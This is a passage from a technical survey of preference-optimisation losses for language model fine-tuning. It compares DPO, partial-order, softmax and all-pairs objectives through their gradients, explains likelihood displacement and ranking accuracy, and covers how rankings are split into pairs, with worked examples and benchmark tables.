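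How the graph gets its arrows is a separate problem. In their programming experiments, Liu, Sun and colleagues formed layers from the fraction of tests passed. B passes two tests, while C and D pass one each, so B goes above both. The arrow from B to C therefore adds an order that the tests don't support. The GraphDPO loss can work without that arrow, but the team tested it only on layers.

### Adding up the allowed rankings

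POLPO, the method of Yamashita and colleagues, minimises the negative log of the partial-order likelihood, where the allowed rankings are those that agree with the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POLPO}}=-\log\sum_{\text{allowed rankings}}P(\text{ranking})$$

Yamashita and colleagues apply an existing likelihood to language models by using the implicit reward as the score. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) had already used this likelihood, which treats a partial order as the set of all complete orders that extend it.

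They illustrate the sum with three programs whose test results happen to match those of B, C and D. The only comparison among these is B ≻ D, and three rankings agree with it: B ≻ C ≻ D, B ≻ D ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ D. Writing $T=w_B+w_C+w_D$, their total probability is

$$\frac{w_B}{T}\cdot\frac{w_C}{w_C+w_D}+\frac{w_B}{T}\cdot\frac{w_D}{w_C+w_D}+\frac{w_C}{T}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_D}$$

The first two terms add up to $w_B/T$. Taking out this common factor leaves

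$$\frac{w_B}{T}\Big(1+\frac{w_C}{w_B+w_D}\Big)=\frac{w_B}{T}\cdot\frac{T}{w_B+w_D}=\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_D}$$

C cancels out, leaving the ordinary DPO loss on B and D, so the developer doesn't have to decide where C belongs. C's probability can still change during training because all responses share the model's parameters, but the loss doesn't directly raise or lower C's score. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) shows that this is a general property of Plackett–Luce, in which the probability of a given order on some of the items doesn't depend on the scores of the rest.

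Adding A, which beats the other three, gives three allowed rankings of all four programs. A comes first in each, so the total is

$$P=\frac{w_A}{W}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_D}$$

The loss is a one-versus-many softmax for A plus a DPO term for B and D. C appears only in the first term, which ranks A above C.

GraphDPO produces the same two terms for this order, so its loss here is exact apart from the averaging. Yamashita and colleagues show that this happens whenever each response has at most one immediate superior. Here D loses to both A and B, but A also beats B, so only B is immediately above D. In the two-against-two example, C and D each have two immediate superiors, A and B, so the loss is not exact. In their coding experiments, GraphDPO's objective differed from the joint likelihood for about 80–90% of the groups that contained any comparison. Most of these groups had several responses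 with identical test results that beat the same lower responses.

For larger groups, POLPO avoids listing rankings by building them from the top. At each step, a response is eligible for the next place if no remaining response beats it. Let $H(R)$ be the probability that the remaining set $R$ comes out in an allowed order:

$$H(R)=\sum_{i\text{ eligible in }R}\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in R}w_j}\,H(R\setminus\{i\}),\qquad H(\varnothing)=1$$

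The denominator also includes the ineligible responses. If it covered only the eligible ones, the total would always be 1 and the model would learn nothing. Storing $H$ for each subset takes at most 256 values for eight responses, compared with 40,320 rankings. The number of subsets still doubles with each extra response, and Yamashita and colleagues set a limit of 16 responses for any block that doesn't split into separate layers. With eight responses per prompt, the calculation added less than 0.1% to training time.

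### Comparisons across several criteria

The rule that turned test results into a partial order is called Pareto dominance. It also applies to graded criteria, where one response beats another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one.

More criteria tend to leave more pairs unordered. If two responses each passed every test with probability 1/2, independently, one would dominate the other 59% of the time with three tests but only 11% of the time with ten. When no response in a group dominates another, POLPO's loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if every response is flawed. This is the main weakness of leaving such pairs unordered. A rule that counted passed tests would still rank a program that passed seven tests above one that passed two different tests.

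Real test results overlap much more than independent ones would. Yamashita and colleagues found that in at most about 1% of their coding groups, responses had different test results but none dominated another. Most groups that contained comparisons formed ranked layers. Partial orders that don't fit into layers made up about 14–23% of all groups on two coding datasets, APPS and AceCode, and at most about 7% on MBPP, where each problem has only three tests. A layered loss would therefore distort a minority of these groups, but a substantial minority on problems with many tests.

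A developer who knows something about the trade-offs can recover some of the missing comparisons. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) generalises Pareto dominance to a "preference cone". Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ be the criterion scores of two responses, and let each row of a matrix $M$ hold one set of weights on the criteria. Then

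$$\mathbf{x}\succ\mathbf{y}\quad\text{if}\quad M(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})\ge\mathbf{0}\ \text{ and }\ M(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})\ne\mathbf{0}$$

Suppose one response is 2 points more truthful than another but 1 point less helpful. Pareto dominance leaves them unordered. If the developer believes that a point of truthfulness is worth between one and three points of helpfulness, the rows of weights for truthfulness and helpfulness are (1, 1) and (3, 1). The weighted differences are $2-1=1$ and $6-1=5$, both positive, so the more truthful response ranks higher under every weighting in that range. This rule also produces a strict partial order, so POLPO can use it directly. With only one row, the rule ranks responses by a weighted sum and leaves only exact ties unordered.

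## How the gradients differ

Each loss raises the implicit rewards of some responses and lowers those of others. The amounts are the negative derivatives of the loss:

$$u_i=-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}$$

A positive $u_i$ pushes a response's score up, and a negative one pushes it down. For a single DPO pair, $u_i$ is $\sigma(s_l-s_w)$ for the preferred response and $-\sigma(s_l-s_w)$ for the dispreferred one. Its magnitude is close to 1 when the dispreferred response scores far higher, 1/2 when the scores are equal, and close to 0 when the preferred response scores far higher.

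With one preferred response $w$ and several dispreferred ones, adding up the pair losses gives

$$u_w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(s_{l_i}-s_w),\qquad u_{l_i}=-\sigma(s_{l_i}-s_w)$$

The gradient that lowers each dispreferred response depends only on the gap between that response and the preferred one. The gradient that raises the preferred response grows with the number of dispreferred responses, $n$, and its size can approach $n$.

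The one-versus-many softmax loss is $-s_w+\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Differentiating the log of the sum gives each response's softmax share $p_j$, so

$$u_w=1-p_w,\qquad u_{l_i}=-p_{l_i}$$

The upward push on the preferred response can't exceed 1, however many dispreferred responses there are. The total downward push is the same size, and it is split among the dispreferred responses in proportion to their exponentiated scores. Chen, Tan and colleagues argue that this weighting helps S-DPO learn from hard negatives, the dispreferred responses that the model still gives a high implicit reward. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) derives the same rule for models that search collections of images.

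The complete-ranking loss is a sum of such softmax losses, one for each stage, as *C2-DPO* (2025) also writes it, so its pushes add up stage by stage. If $p_j^{(k)}$ is the share of the response in position $j$ at stage $k$, then

$$u_j=\mathbb{1}[j<K]-\sum_{k=1}^{\min(j,\,K-1)}p_j^{(k)}$$

The indicator adds 1 for the stage that the response wins, which every response except the last has.

### At the start of training

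When training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is initially zero. The table gives the pushes for the four programs at the start of training. The ranking losses use the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, and the partial order comes from the unit tests.

| Loss | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair, A against C | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| One-versus-many softmax | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
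| Sum of A's three pairs | 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Complete ranking | 3/4 | 5/12 | −1/12 | −13/12 |
| Sum of all six pairs | 3/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 |
| Partial-order likelihood | 3/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/4 |

For example, the complete-ranking loss pushes B down by 1/4 at the first stage, which A wins, and up by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 at the second, which B wins. The net push is 5/12 upward.

The implicit reward measures only change since the reference model, so at the start of training all the scores are equal and hard negatives get no extra weight. A wrong program that the model writes 10% of the time gets the same weight as one it almost never writes. Later, a negative counts as hard only if training has failed to lower its probability or has raised it. PRO instead uses the model's own log-probability per token as the score, so it gives probable responses more weight from the first step.

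The direction of B's gradient depends on how the developer interprets the labels. The one-versus-many softmax loss pushes B down, although it is the second-best program, while both ranking losses push it up. The tests show only that C is worse than A. The partial-order likelihood pushes C down by 1/4, while the complete-ranking loss, which assumes an order the tests don't support, pushes it down more than four times as hard.

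The all-pairs loss pushes responses up and down symmetrically, but the complete-ranking loss pushes the last response down harder than it pushes the first one up, because the last response loses at every stage. With eight responses, the complete-ranking loss initially pushes the first by 0.875 and the last by −1.72. It initially raises the top five responses, while the all-pairs loss raises the top four.

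### When the scores separate

Suppose that later in training the preferred response has a score of 0 and three dispreferred responses have scores of 2, 0 and −2.

| Loss | Preferred, 0 | Dispreferred, 2 | Dispreferred, 0 | Dispreferred, −2 | Hardest one's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-many softmax | 0.895 | −0.776 | −0.105 | −0.014 | 87% |
| Sum of the three pairs | 1.500 | −0.881 | −0.500 | −0.119 | 59% |
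| DMPO | 0.500 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 33% |

The softmax loss concentrates its gradient on the hardest negative, the response that most needs to become less likely. This is a drawback if that response is a false negative. The pairwise loss also gives the hardest negative the largest gradient, but it continues to lower the probability of the other negatives. DMPO compares the preferred response with the average of the others, so it gives every negative the same weight in the gradient.

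The sum of pairs gives a larger gradient than the softmax loss until the model clearly favors the preferred response. If all three dispreferred responses are 5 points ahead, the upward push on the preferred response's score is 2.98 under the sum and 1.00 under the softmax loss. If all the scores are equal, the push is twice as large under the sum. If the preferred response is 5 points ahead, both pushes are about 0.02, because $p_{l_i}$ and $\sigma(s_{l_i}-s_w)$ are both close to $e^{s_{l_i}-s_w}$. A developer who switches from the softmax loss to the sum therefore gets larger steps early in training and on the worst failures, but similar ones late in training.

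A larger $\beta$ makes the softmax loss focus on hard negatives sooner, and makes the gradients fade sooner once the order is right. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards of two responses differ by 2 only after the ratio of their probabilities has changed by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, which takes a change of about 10% per token over a 200-token response. With $\beta=1$, a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, is enough.

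A response in the middle of a ranking is pushed up by comparisons with responses ranked below it and down by comparisons with those ranked above it. Under the complete-ranking loss, these pushes nearly cancel for D at the start, leaving −1/12. If the scores of A, B, D and C are instead 2, 1, 3 and −1, which wrongly puts D first, the net pushes become 0.76, 0.79, −1.51 and −0.05. Middle responses therefore contribute little to the gradient at first but can dominate it when the model misplaces them.

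### When several responses are preferred

The losses for sets of responses differ most in how they treat a preferred response that scores lower than the other preferred responses. Suppose A and B are both preferred to C and D, and A scores 4 while B, C and D score 0.

| Loss | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order likelihood | 0.004 | 0.666 |
| GraphDPO, summed | 0.035 | 0.667 |
| Mult-DPO | −0.896 | 0.965 |
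| MPO | 0.034 | 0.001 |

B is level with two worse programs, so it should be pushed up, and every loss except MPO pushes it up strongly. In the derivatives that Leng and colleagues list, MPO pushes each preferred response in proportion to its softmax share, so the one with the largest share receives most of the push.

### Scale and direction

Some of these differences are only in scale. At the start of training, the softmax loss and the sum of A's three pairwise losses push the four programs in the same proportions, but the gradients of the pairwise sum are twice as large. For a group of $K$ responses, they are $K/2$ times as large. If every group has the same size, the developer can compensate by changing the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, does much of this automatically because it divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent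 gradients.

Averaging can reverse which loss has the larger gradient. Leng and colleagues average their softmax loss over the preferred responses and their all-pairs loss over all the pairs. With eight preferred and eight dispreferred responses, the initial gradient for each preferred response has magnitude 1/9 under softmax and 1/16 under all pairs. If the training objective also includes a term of fixed size, such as the added likelihood term in their experiments, averaging changes the balance between that term and the preference loss.

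Adjusting the learning rate cannot reproduce a change in the gradient's direction. For example, it cannot turn pushes of 3/4, 5/12, −1/12 and −13/12 into 3/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −3/2. LiPO-λ deliberately changes the direction by giving some pairs more weight than others. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) uses the same weights for mathematical reasoning, with ten solutions to each problem. These weights depend on the model's current ranking, so at the first step, when all the implicit rewards are tied, they depend partly on how the software breaks ties.

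The direction of the gradient can matter even when the labels are unbiased. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so raising $\theta$ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response the highest probability, 48%. With 50 comparisons of the middle response against the worst and only five of each other pair, the best response falls from 33% to 21% and becomes the least likely. The 50 comparisons make the middle response more likely by raising $\theta$, which also makes the best response less likely, even though it isn't in any of them.

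A real language model has far more parameters, but its responses also share them, so choosing which pairs to include, or how much weight to give each stage of a ranking, can change the order the model learns.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

Every loss in the table of starting pushes depends only on the gaps between scores, so its pushes add up to zero. The same change in the gaps therefore has the same effect on the loss, whether the preferred response's score rises or the others fall by more than it does.

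*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO loss can reach its minimum by driving the dispreferred response's probability to zero, whatever nonzero probability the preferred one has. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1, and $\beta=0.1$. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.05, the loss is 0.63. If it changes them to 0.2 and 0.001, the loss is lower, at 0.52, even though the preferred response is now half as likely as before.

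That shows why the loss permits a fall, but not why training would cause one. The push on the preferred response's score is always upward, so a fall must come from the parameters that the responses share. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $g_l$ the same for the dispreferred response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

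$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the step size times $\beta$ times the push. The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how much a parameter change that raises one response also raises the other. If it is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, then pushing the dispreferred response down lowers the preferred one by more than the upward push raises it.

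For example, let $g_w$ have length 1, $g_l$ length 2, and their inner product be 1.6. The log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.6$C$ and that of the dispreferred one by 2.4$C$. The gap between them grows by 1.8$C$, so the loss still decreases. Yuan and colleagues found that the dispreferred response often has the larger gradient. They also show that the inner product tends to grow when the responses share more tokens.

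The same calculation works for one preferred response against several. If $a_i$ is each dispreferred response's share of the downward push, then

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\Big(\|g_w\|^2-\sum_i a_i\langle g_w,g_{l_i}\rangle\Big)$$

Adding more dispreferred responses averages this drag but doesn't remove it. The softmax loss may even make the drag worse, because a dispreferred response that closely resembles the preferred one will tend to rise with it, becoming a hard negative with a larger $a_i$.

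*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that every loss on a single pair moves the parameters along the same two directions, $g_w$ and $g_l$, and that the losses differ only in the weights they give them. DPO weights them equally. In the numerical example, the preferred response would become more likely and the dispreferred one less likely if the upward weight were between 1.6 and 2.5 times the downward one. The paper's method rescales the weights during training to keep their ratio in this range.

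### Where the probability goes

If both responses become less likely, others must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in probability likelihood displacement. To study it in a simple setting, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with a single token for each response. The preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every case. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

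A model with one adjustable number, $h$, shows how this can happen. Its scores for the next word are $h$ for "Yes", $-h$ for "No" and $-2h$ for "Never". Training widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which is $h$, so it raises $h$. If $h$ goes from 0 to 1, the probability of "Never" falls from 33% to 4% and that of "No" from 33% to 11%, while "Yes" rises to 84%. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings and differ in this model in that "Never" is further from "Yes", so training them apart moves the model towards "Yes".

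Because of this, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused fewer unsafe requests after Razin and colleagues trained it to prefer some refusals to others. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They could predict which pairs would cause the drop from the model's internal representations. Their measure has the same form as the condition above: the similarity between the two responses' representations minus the squared length of the preferred response's representation. Removing the pairs with high values limited the drop more than adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability.

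Such a term can also have a much larger gradient than DPO. Cho and colleagues note that with $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the added term, its gradient with respect to the preferred response's log-probability is at least ten times as large as DPO's. The ratio grows as the order improves, because DPO's gradient shrinks while the added term's stays constant.

Another cause is the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token in a softmax moves probability from other tokens to the most likely one. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. One gradient step of size 1 that only pushes down the last token changes these to 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The last token lost less than one percentage point, so most of the leading token's gain came from the two in the middle. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the effect is stronger when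 the dispreferred response is already improbable, as it is late in DPO training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) likewise traces the effect to easy negatives, whose part of the gradient can stay large even when the loss is small.

If two responses differ in a single token, DPO's upward push on the preferred token offsets this squeezing. But once two long responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so no upward push exactly matches each downward push.

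Mouiche and Bahi measured the result in a small model, Pythia 410M, trained on human-labelled dialogues. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), they report these average changes in log-probability:

| Method | Preferred | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

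A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's most probable output rose by 5.85 over the same training. Gate-DPO, the paper's own method, weakens the gradient that lowers a dispreferred response's probability once that probability is low. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses, and Cal-DPO adds a target for the implicit reward itself. Although all three produced a smaller gap than DPO, they lowered the preferred response's probability far less, so the size of the gap alone is a poor measure of how well training is going.

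Displacement doesn't always make the model's writing worse. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in a response's probability. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10. A response can therefore become much less likely as a whole even if the model would still write most of it. They added a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses steady, after adjusting for length. The penalty raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20% in relative terms, so the fall in probability probably did some harm.

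Some decline is also unavoidable if the responses come from the reference model. The average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

so any change to the model lowers it. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to Rafailov and colleagues the conclusion that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. That follows if the preferred responses are themselves typical of the reference model, for instance because developers had already fine-tuned it on them. If they are the better half of its samples, they can still rise while the rest fall further.

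The problem also occurs in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled response against the average reward of its group. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) applied GRPO to groups of eight answers to maths problems and found that some correct answers became less likely or only slightly more likely. In the examples it examined, the incorrect answers in those groups were nearly correct or had the right result in the wrong format. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO-type methods.

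However, weakening every downward push would be the wrong remedy. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the upward and downward pushes at earlier points in DPO training had made the model's final answers more likely. For prompts like those in training, the upward pushes contributed most. For a different set of prompts, the downward pushes made the final answers less likely early in training but more likely later. The downward pushes may therefore help the model apply what it has learned to new prompts.

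### How often training reorders responses

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the implicit rewards. They call this ranking accuracy. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

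On the AlpacaFarm dataset, four 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer text is less probable, which lowers these figures. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 53% or 54%, barely better than guessing. By one calculation, a model that minimised the DPO loss perfectly would typically reach between 93% and 99% without the adjustment.

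Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five passes through the data. At the point of lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had in the wrong order. Until then, the loss had fallen mostly because training widened gaps that were already in the right direction. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting.

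They also worked out how low the loss must go to correct a pair. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model's log-probability for the dispreferred response exceeds that for the preferred one. At the moment when the trained model makes the two equally likely, their implicit rewards differ by $\beta c$. The order is therefore right only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

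With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=1$, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.644 before the order changes. With $c=20$ it must fall to 0.127, and with $c=50$ to 0.007. At that point in the $c=50$ case, the gradient's push has also shrunk to 0.007, so training barely affects the pair. Differences of 50 are easy to reach when responses contain hundreds of tokens, and the pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones. Switching to a softmax or complete-ranking loss doesn't change the gap of $\beta c$ that each pair needs.

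Reordering seems easier when the responses are short. *LLMAdBench* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with DPO to predict which of two advertising responses people would prefer, if either. Each training example had one preferred verdict and two dispreferred ones. Over five passes through the data, accuracy on new examples rose from 40.3% to 50.5% in one version of the task and from 36.5% to 55.8% in another. Most of the gain came in the first two passes.

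High ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee good writing. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training, its ranking accuracy and its win rate in a GPT-4 evaluation rose together at first. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

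## What extra comparisons add and how much of it is redundant

A ranking of eight responses gives 28 pairs, but the losses depend only on the gaps between scores, and eight scores have seven independent gaps. If A is 1 point above B and B is 2 points above D, then A must be 3 points above D, so comparing A with D adds no independent gap. The comparison can still reduce noise, and how much depends on how the developer collected it.

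Each of the 28 pairs adds new evidence if a different annotator judges it. But if one annotator ranks all eight responses, the 28 results come from a single judgement, and an annotator who underrates A gets up to seven pairs wrong at once. A reward model that scores all eight can make the same error, and will repeat it if the developer runs it again.

The Plackett–Luce model gives a way to measure the overlap. Suppose $K$ responses are equally good. One ranking of them gives the same precision as the following number of separately judged random pairs, where $H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$:

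$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}\ \text{ with the all-pairs loss},\qquad 2(K-H_K)\ \text{ with the complete-ranking loss}$$

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Independent gaps | Worth in separate pairs, all-pairs loss | Worth in separate pairs, complete-ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 9.3 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 21.2 | 25.2 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length, but the information grows roughly in proportion to the length, and most of the added information is about the added responses. Under the all-pairs loss, ranking 16 responses instead of 8 reduces the variance of the estimated gap between any two of the original 8 by only about 6%.

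Treating the 28 pairs as independent data therefore overstates the evidence threefold and makes error bars 1.7 times too narrow. If a training objective sums the 28 losses and balances them against a fixed penalty, the labels get three times the weight they should have.

Dependence between the pairs makes the summed gradient noisier but doesn't bias the scores. In a Plackett–Luce ranking, response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability $\sigma(s_i-s_j)$, so each pair's gradient averages to zero at the true scores. The sum therefore also averages to zero, however strongly the pairs depend on each other.

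### The cost of splitting a ranking

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed both ways of using a ranking. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features and that rankings follow Plackett–Luce. One estimator maximises the probability of the whole ranking. The other splits the ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. Both find the right weights with enough data, but the pairwise estimator has a larger variance in the long run:

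$$V=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[GG^{\top}\big]\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $G$ is the gradient from one ranking, summed over its pairs, and $\Sigma$ is the average curvature of the summed loss. If the pairs were independent, $\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]$ would equal $\Sigma$ and the variance would be $\Sigma^{-1}$. When the pairs share a ranking, the products of different pairs' gradients in $GG^\top$ don't average to zero. In the example of eight equally good responses, these products triple the variance.

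For limited data, the paper's error bounds instead favor the pairwise estimator, because the bound for the complete-ranking estimator contains an extra factor of $K^2$. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan think this probably comes from a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage. They also assume that $K$ is small, because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite advice to rank no more than seven.

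Their analysis also suggests which extra comparisons are worth collecting. A comparison of two responses provides information about the difference between their features, so it adds most when earlier comparisons cover that difference poorly. If the dataset already has many pairs in which the worse program crashes on an empty list, another one adds little, even if the prompt is new.

The Plackett–Luce model also implies that comparisons with no response in common are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this to get $K/2$ independent comparisons from one ranking of $K$ items. For instance, an annotator who ranks four copies of A and four copies of B provides, under the model, four independent comparisons of A with B. The paper warns that this benefit may be an artifact of the model, because a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

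### Which pairs recover the right scores

Statisticians call the splitting of rankings into pairs rank-breaking. Some ways of doing it give the wrong scores even with unlimited data. Suppose the exponentiated scores of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 1. The Plackett–Luce probabilities of the six rankings are then:

| A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.381 | 0.190 | 0.229 | 0.057 | 0.095 | 0.048 |

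The next table gives the odds that a developer would see after keeping only certain pairs from a very large number of such rankings.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| First against each of the others | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Adjacent pairs | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| First against last | 3.33 | 2.40 | 8.00 |
| Top two against last | 2.73 | 2.13 | 5.82 |

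Only the first two rows give the true odds. Adjacent pairs understate every gap because whether a pair stays in the data depends on its outcome. When A beats C by a wide margin, B often lands between them and the pair drops out. When C beats A, the margin is usually narrow, so the pair is more likely to stay, and the data end up with too many upsets.

Keeping only the first and last responses overstates the gaps. In the resulting dataset, C beats A only when C comes first and A last, which is much rarer than C finishing above A. The top-two rule overstates the gaps for a similar reason.

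Under Plackett–Luce, the odds that response A rather than B ranks first equal the ratio of their exponentiated scores, so comparing the top-ranked response with each of the others recovers the right scores. The same holds at every later stage of the ranking, so a developer can also compare the response in any chosen position with all those below it. Comparing the top-ranked response with just one of the others, chosen at random, also recovers the right scores, but with more noise.

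All five rules put the three responses in the right order here, so the errors matter less to a developer who needs only the order. The errors also occur only when the rankings are noisy. If a reward model always ranks A above C, then A beats C every time under every rule that keeps this pair, and no finite gap between the two fits that result.

### Near-copies of one mistake

Near-identical responses violate the Plackett–Luce model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because annotators' opinions of them aren't independent. An annotator who dislikes a program will dislike a copy with renamed variables for the same reason.

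Suppose annotators prefer program A to program D 80% of the time, and the developer then adds copies of D with the variables renamed. Annotators who prefer A to D also prefer A to every copy, so A is still chosen as the best 80% of the time. The one-versus-many softmax loss treats each copy as a separate competitor with its own chance of winning, so fitting A's 80% share requires a wider gap between the scores of A and D.

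| Versions of D in the group | A's share predicted from the true gap | Gap fitted by the softmax loss | Implied chance that A beats D | Gap fitted by the all-pairs loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 57% | 2.48 | 92% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 36% | 3.33 | 97% | 1.39 |

With $m$ versions of D, the softmax loss overstates the gap by $\log m$. The all-pairs loss avoids this error because it depends on how often A beats each version, which is 80% of the time, and not on how often A beats them all at once.

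But the all-pairs loss still counts the same fault several times in its gradient. Suppose a group has A as the preferred response, and B and three versions of D as dispreferred responses. When all the scores are equal, the softmax loss pushes each dispreferred response down by 1/5, and the summed loss over A's pairs pushes each down by 1/2. The three versions of D respond to almost the same parameter changes, so both losses push against D's fault three times as hard as against B's. Averaging over the pairs makes all the pushes smaller but leaves this ratio unchanged.

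The softmax loss has a further problem when the model overrates the copies. Suppose A and B score 0 and each version of D scores 2. The softmax loss pushes B down by 0.107 when there is one version of D, but by only 0.041 when there are three, because the copies take up more of the total. The sum of pairs pushes B down by 0.5 in both cases.

Removing near-copies before training solves both problems. If the developer wants to keep them, dividing each copy's exponentiated score by the number of copies makes the group count as one competitor. Choice models with correlated noise do this more gradually. In the nested logit model, which Tang and Feng mention as an alternative but don't test, a cluster of similar responses competes with a combined weight of

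$$\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{cluster}}e^{s_i/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda},\qquad 0<\lambda\le1$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary softmax sum. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $m$ equal copies count as one. Someone still has to decide which responses to group and how similar they are.

### Training on groups of up to sixteen

Leng and colleagues tested whether larger groups of responses help in practice when fine-tuning a language model. They sampled responses to Olmo 3's preference prompts from 16 models, ranging from Qwen3 0.6B to gpt-oss-120b. Near-copies were therefore probably less common than among samples from one model. They used a reward model's scores to split each group in half, then discarded the scores. Of the three models they trained, the two smaller ones used groups of 16 and the largest used groups of eight.

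They compared MPO, the all-pairs loss, the one-versus-many softmax loss averaged over the preferred responses, and a fourth group loss they call Margin. Margin applies the DPO loss to the difference between the average preferred score and the average dispreferred score. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
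| Imitating preferred responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that training on groups of responses consistently beats training on single pairs. The results on both Olmo models support this when the single pair is chosen at random. But on Gemma, the random pair tied with the best group loss and beat the other three group losses.

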